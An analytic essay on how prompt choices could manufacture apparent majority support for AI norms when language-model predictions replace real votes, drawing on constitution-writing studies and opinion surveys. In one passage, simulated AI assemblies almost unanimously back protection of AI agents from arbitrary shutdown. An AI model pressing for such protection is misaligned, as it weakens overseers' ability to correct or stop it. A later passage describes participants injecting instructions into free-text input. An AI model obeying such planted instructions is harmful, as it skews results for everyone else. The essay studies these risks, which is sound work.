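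Past questions can give a rough idea of how wrong a new prediction might be. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) constructs a confidence interval for a new question by testing the model on similar questions that people have already answered. More simulated answers make the interval narrower, so the method limits their number to keep the real result inside the interval for most of the old questions.

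If the method allowed 40 simulated answers, a prediction of 58% would have an interval from about 36% to 80%, using the simpler formula and the usual safety factor. An interval this wide gives little indication of whether the norm has a majority.

The guarantee also assumes that the old and new questions are random draws from the same collection, but newly drafted AI norms may be unlike anything in past surveys. Even when the assumption holds, the intervals are right only for a given share of questions on average, and nobody can tell which norms are the exceptions.

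A prediction about a statement can't be checked without asking participants about that statement. Corrections from other norms are a poor substitute, because the wording of one statement can shift all the predictions about it. Suppose random samples show that a prompt overstates approval of three norms by 8, 9 and 10 points. Subtracting 9 points from its prediction for a fourth norm is a reasonable guess, but that norm's wording might lower predicted approval. Finding out requires asking real people about the finished statement, as Fish and colleagues did in their second survey.

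## Can whoever writes the prompts decide which AI norms appear to have majority support?

Whoever writes the prompts can probably decide whether an AI norm appears to have majority support when the public is split roughly in half on it, the process counts predicted approval, and nobody asks participants about the finished statement. This is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have varied the prompt while predicting how real participants would vote on AI norms. The evidence comes from studies of elections, shopping, psychology scales and city budgets, plus a few experiments on AI policy that measured something else.

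Prompt writers can't always decide which norms appear to have majority support. The best-known process for AI norms counts real votes, and opinion on some questions about AI is too lopsided for a small shift in predicted approval to change the majority.

### Accident, selection and slanting

Suppose only 45% of participants would approve of the norm "A chatbot should ask before it stores personal details", but a report puts predicted approval at 53%. This could happen in three ways.

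The prompt writer may have written one reasonable prompt and run it once, without noticing that listing "approve" first added eight points. Or the writer may have tried several reasonable prompts and picked one after seeing the results. Someone who expects the norm to be popular may honestly take a result of 44% as a sign of a faulty prompt, rewrite it, and stop once the result looks sensible. Or the writer may have deliberately slanted the prompt to get a majority, for example by leaving participants' complaints about pop-up requests out of their personas.

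The published figure is 53% whether the writer slanted the prompt by accident, selected which run to publish, or slanted the prompt deliberately, so readers need more information to tell which happened. A second prompt written by someone else may reveal an accident, and a complete log of runs shows selection. Both checks can miss deliberate slanting, because the writer can slant every prompt in the log and the second prompt may use the same edited personas. Real answers from a random sample of participants would correct the total in all three cases.

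A process that covers many norms can also produce several false majorities even if nobody searches for prompts that create them. If 50 norms all lack majority support and a single prompt has a 10% chance of giving each one a false majority, an average of five will appear to have majority support.

### Twenty tries at a majority

Suppose that 10% of all defensible prompts would give a certain norm a majority. A writer who runs one of them at random has a 10% chance of getting a majority. If the writer runs 20 independently, the chance that at least one gives a majority is

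$$1-(1-0.10)^{20}=0.88$$

Seven tries are enough to make the chance better than even.

This calculation assumes that the result of one prompt gives no information about the result of the next. Real prompts break this assumption because writers rarely start from scratch. They tend to keep the model and the personas and change a sentence or the order of the answers, so the new prompt shares most of the old one's errors. The effect on the calculation can be large:

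| How the 20 prompts are related | Chance of at least one majority |
|---|---|
| All independent | 88% |
| Five versions on each of four models, with the result depending only on the model | 34% |
| All give the same result | 10% |

Dependence can also help the writer. If the first few tries show that one model predicts higher approval than the others and that one paraphrase adds a few points, combining the two is much more likely to produce a majority than another configuration picked at random. The spread that Cummins found across 252 configurations suggests that writers often have plenty of variation to exploit.

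The 10% is an invented figure, and the share of defensible prompts that give a majority would differ between norms. If no defensible prompt gives a norm a majority, trying more of them won't produce one. If 40% of them do, five independent tries have a 92% chance of producing at least one majority.

Publishing all 20 results, or choosing a reporting rule in advance, such as always reporting the median, would solve the selection problem. With all 20 published, readers would typically see about two majorities and 18 minorities. Neither approach would remove an error that all 20 prompts share.

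### A constitution based on real votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to let the public choose AI norms, asked 1,002 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The rules were for Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles, its constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements using Polis, an online platform. The selection used only these votes, not predictions of what participants would think of statements they hadn't seen.

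The researchers still made many choices that affected the outcome. They supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, removed or rewrote unsuitable statements, and ended up with 275. They argue that the starting statements probably made little difference among so many. The rule for choosing the winning statements mattered more. Polis sorted voters into two groups by voting pattern, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did.

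A statement needed a score of about 0.723, the score it would get if 85% of each group agreed. A statement with 95% agreement in the larger group (708 people) and 50% in the smaller one (386 people) would have had about 79% support overall but a score of only 0.475. This rule protects the smaller group, but it is much stricter than requiring a majority.

Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic already used, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. The cut-off therefore came from the length of that constitution, not from a view about how much support is enough. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so a slightly longer constitution would probably have included statements that narrowly missed.

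The researchers also changed the wording after the vote by merging similar statements and turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these steps introduce "researcher degrees of freedom". They published the data and the code for creating the constitution, so anyone can test a different cut-off on the same votes, which would not exist if approval had only been predicted.

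### Scores for principles that nobody had seen

Grounded Constitutional AI, a method Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues described in *Beyond Preferences* (January 2026), also produces a list of principles, but without a vote. It used two collections of text that people had written earlier. In one, annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and explained which they preferred. In the other, people described the principles that AI should follow in general. A language model turned both into short candidate principles, an algorithm grouped similar candidates, and the model summarised each group. The method scored principles differently depending on which collection they came from.

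For principles drawn from the comparisons, a language model looked at each pair of replies and chose the one that better followed the principle, or abstained if the principle was irrelevant. The score was

$$\frac{\text{choices that matched the annotator's}}{\text{relevant comparisons}+9}$$

A principle relevant to 100 comparisons that matched the annotator in 70 would score 70/109, or 0.64. One relevant to only six that matched in all of them would score 6/15, or 0.40, because adding 9 to the denominator lowers the score more when a principle is rarely relevant.

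For the general principles, the score measured how close the statements in a group were in meaning, based on numerical representations of the text. Bell and colleagues treat this closeness as a rough substitute for consensus, but it shows only that the people who raised a topic described it in similar terms. If 30 people wrote that a chatbot should never refuse a request, their statements would be close together even if everyone else in the survey disagreed.

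The five highest-scoring principles of each kind formed the constitution. Bell and colleagues warn against treating the scores as stakeholder support, because the stakeholders have never seen the principles. They say developers should check a constitution with those stakeholders before using it. A different prompt for writing or matching the principles could change which ten are chosen, but if developers do check with stakeholders, the prompt writer controls only the list of candidate principles.

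### Committees, digital twins and predicted ratings

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which citizens suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and model developers votes on them. When disagreement persists, the constitution includes the minority's version alongside the main one.

The researchers tested this procedure only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. They assigned probabilities, such as an 85% chance that an honest committee member judges a proposal correctly, rather than using a language model to predict anyone's views. The process withstood up to 55% of citizens trying to insert harmful provisions when developers held half of the seats, and any percentage when developers held at least 75%.

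The simulation assumed that every developer was honest, so it leaves out the case that matters most here, in which the people running the process want a particular result. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the procedure makes value choices that no democratic process has authorised.

Predictions play a larger part in Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026), but on a different subject. It used Brazilian volunteers' choices between pairs of proposals from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes to train models to predict the volunteers' other choices.

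The process that Fish and colleagues used for opinions on abortion relies more directly on predicted ratings, but it is meant to find statements that represent different parts of the public, not to identify a majority. So none of these processes has been used to claim that most people support an AI norm from predicted approval alone. The danger is that somebody could make such a claim without collecting real votes, particularly when collecting them is slow or expensive.

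### Changing an agent's instructions

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest experiment on AI policy, but it measured influence over a group decision, not predicted approval. AI agents represented simulated people in discussions about how to divide a budget among four priorities, and another model wrote the final budget. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and ownership of personal data.

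Influence was the similarity, from 0 to 100, between the budget a simulated person wanted and the one the group adopted. If someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences would add up to 40 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

The researchers randomised the agents' instructions, speaking order and models in nearly 6,000 discussions, then ran another 6,000 using only Google's Gemini models. The second set gave these results:

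| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Writing 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Lowest instead of highest level of cooperativeness | 3.1 |
| Stating the person's preferences in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |
| More analytical arguments | No significant effect |

The first two figures are approximate because they extend the average effect of a small change across the whole range. None of the gains looks large by itself, but having an agent in the discussion at all added only 6.2 points compared with the budgets of groups that the person had no part in, and switching from very short to long messages added more than half as much.

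In the simulation, the instructions came from the people being represented, but whoever runs such a system could also set them. Giving every agent the same instructions might make the effects cancel out, while giving longer messages to the agents of people who favour a certain policy would skew the result. The experiment supports the claim that prompts can change the outcome of an AI-run policy process, but it can't show how many false majorities they would produce.

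### Which norms reach the ballot

The choice of model can also affect which AI norms anyone considers. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 simulated assemblies in which one model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. The characters debated and voted on a constitution for a community of AI agents.

Some themes, such as protection from arbitrary shutdown, appeared in nearly every assembly and met almost no opposition. Others depended heavily on the model. Z-AI models devoted 50% of their clauses to freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% for GPT-OSS. DeepSeek and Gemini devoted about 20% to forbidden conduct and harm, compared with about 8% for Mistral and Z-AI. The models did not add provisions about humans when the prompt left them out.

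These assemblies represented no real people, so their votes are not evidence of public support. But a process that has a model draft the candidate norms could easily have the same bias, because a norm the model never drafts can't win a majority, however accurate the predictions are for the others.

### Human pollsters choose wording too

Human pollsters can also affect results through word choice, such as "forbid" rather than "not allow", and views on AI norms may be especially easy to change this way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. It suggests, without experimental evidence, that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might get different levels of agreement, and it treats the two statements as logically equivalent. They are not quite equivalent, since a chatbot that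 withholds an answer may deceive nobody without being fully honest.

The comparison with pollsters is partly fair, but trying another prompt takes much less work than running another poll. Twenty polls of 1,000 people require 20,000 interviews, while 20 prompts may take an afternoon. Repeating the same wording would also rarely help a dishonest pollster. If real approval is 45%, the chance that at least one of 20 random samples of 1,000 shows a majority is only about 1.5%. The pollster would have to change the wording and pay for a new sample each time.

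If 45% of people approve of one wording and 53% approve of another, both figures describe how people responded. If a model predicts the same figures, both may be wrong, and people may respond the same way to both wordings. A researcher can test a wording effect in people by giving each version to a random half of the sample, but doing this with simulated respondents only measures the model's sensitivity to wording.

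Pollsters also follow standard practices that limit their freedom. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults about AI, includes the exact questions, the sample size and the margin of error. It also shows where Pew reversed the order of the answers for some people, and a footnote gives the old wording of a question that Pew had changed. A report on predicted approval could include all of this, along with the personas, the model version and every configuration the writer tried. This would make the prompt writer's choices easier to check, though it would not make the predictions accurate.

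### Do participants' own words protect them?

A participant's own statements probably make it harder for a prompt writer to change the prediction. If someone has written that chatbots should never store anything without permission, a model is unlikely to predict disapproval just because "approve" is the second option. The Brazilian data support the general idea, since models trained on volunteers' earlier choices predicted their other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone sides with the candidate who shares their political orientation. Gudiño-Rosero also reports that combining a random sample of people with a model's predictions gave a more accurate estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

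But even if predictions are accurate on average, a change in wording could still shift them all in the same direction. Boehmer and colleagues wrote two prompts that used the same participants' comments, yet the prompts sometimes produced opposite predictions for the same person. There seems to be no published estimate of how far a paraphrase shifts predictions for all participants in the same direction when the personas contain participants' own words.

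The prompt writer also decides what participants can contribute to the prompt. In the budget experiment, the agent's interview had only three questions. The first was how to divide the money, and the agent chose the other two. If a participant had strong views on a point that never came up, those views would not have appeared in the prompt.

Participants may not notice when prompts influence a group's decision, because they can still feel well represented. Anthis and colleagues also tested their agents with 746 real people, who generally agreed that the agents had represented their opinions accurately. They rated being represented by an agent at 6.9 out of 10, below joining the discussion themselves (7.6) but above having one model write the policy (6.1). Participants seem to have understood that the decision could still be influenced, since 80% were moderately or extremely worried about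 manipulation.

Participants who answer in free text can also try to manipulate the result by writing instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero simulated this attack with data from a British experiment in which a model summarised people's opinions into a shared statement. The attack's success varied with the balance of opinions and the style of persuasion. A process that accepts free text therefore needs protection from some participants as well as from the prompt writer.

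### Wide margins and close questions

Prompt writers have the least power to change which side appears to have a majority when opinion is lopsided, and surveys of real people suggest where it is. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. They showed people pairs of proposals for regulating AI that differed on three features, and asked which they preferred. The next table combines their results with the Pew survey's. Lundgren and Tallberg's percentages are approximate and show how often people chose a proposal with a given feature, not the share of people who favour that feature.

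| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI make personal information more or less secure? (US) | Less: 71% | Little difference: 10%; more: 3%; not sure: 16% |
| How fast is AI advancing? (US) | Too quickly: 63% | About right: 19%; too slowly: 2%; not sure: 16% |
| Will AI's effect on you be positive or negative? (US) | Negative: 31% | Equally both: 27%; positive: 23%; not sure: 19% |
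| Should regulation put safety or innovation first? (seven countries) | Safety: 56% | Innovation: 44% |
| Should governments or companies be in charge? (seven countries) | Governments: 51.5% | Companies: 48.5% |
| Should regulation be international or national? (seven countries) | International: 51.5% | National: 48.5% |

The answers about speed and personal information would be hard to reverse. A prediction would have to be 13 points too low to miss the majority who think AI is advancing too quickly. The models in Verasight's comparison were off by 4 to 23 points on other political questions. An underestimate of 4 points would leave most of the 13-point margin, but one of 23 points would eliminate it. These answers are beliefs about AI, however, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may still oppose a particular rule to slow it down.

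The results on who should regulate are so close that a two-point shift could reverse them. They also depend on which public the personas represent. People in China preferred national regulation, people in the US had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Brazilians slightly favoured leaving companies in charge, while people in China, Germany, the UK and the US favoured governments. The preference for safety was more consistent, although it was not statistically significant in China.

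Votes on rules for chatbots were also mostly one-sided. On the median statement in the *Collective Constitutional AI* vote, the gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 points, which would be a split of about 87% to 13% if nobody had passed. A small shift would not change such a majority, but it could change whether the statement met a stricter threshold. For example, if predicted agreement in both opinion groups fell from 86% to 81%, the statement's score would fall from 0.74 to 0.66, below the researchers' cut-off.

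Some of these wide margins come from asking about one norm at a time. When Lundgren and Tallberg had people rate each proposal separately, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint on average. People could approve of both national and international regulation in these ratings, but had to choose between them in the other task. Similarly, when Bell and colleagues had 50 people rate single principles from two constitutions for use in governing AI, both sets averaged 4.4 out of 5. But when 51 other people compared the whole constitutions, 40 preferred the same one for that purpose.

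Simulated people also approve of rules readily. In a separate test by Anthis and colleagues, simulated people rated how well rules for groups of AI agents represented their views. They gave an average of 4.65 out of 5 to rules from their own group's discussion and 3.97 to rules from a discussion they had no part in. The researchers switched from written rules to budgets because the agents agreed on the rules almost immediately.

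A prompt writer may therefore be able to produce a majority without shifting any predictions. Separate questions about whether people approve of international regulation and of national regulation would probably each get a comfortable majority. Only a question that makes people choose between the two would show how closely divided they are.
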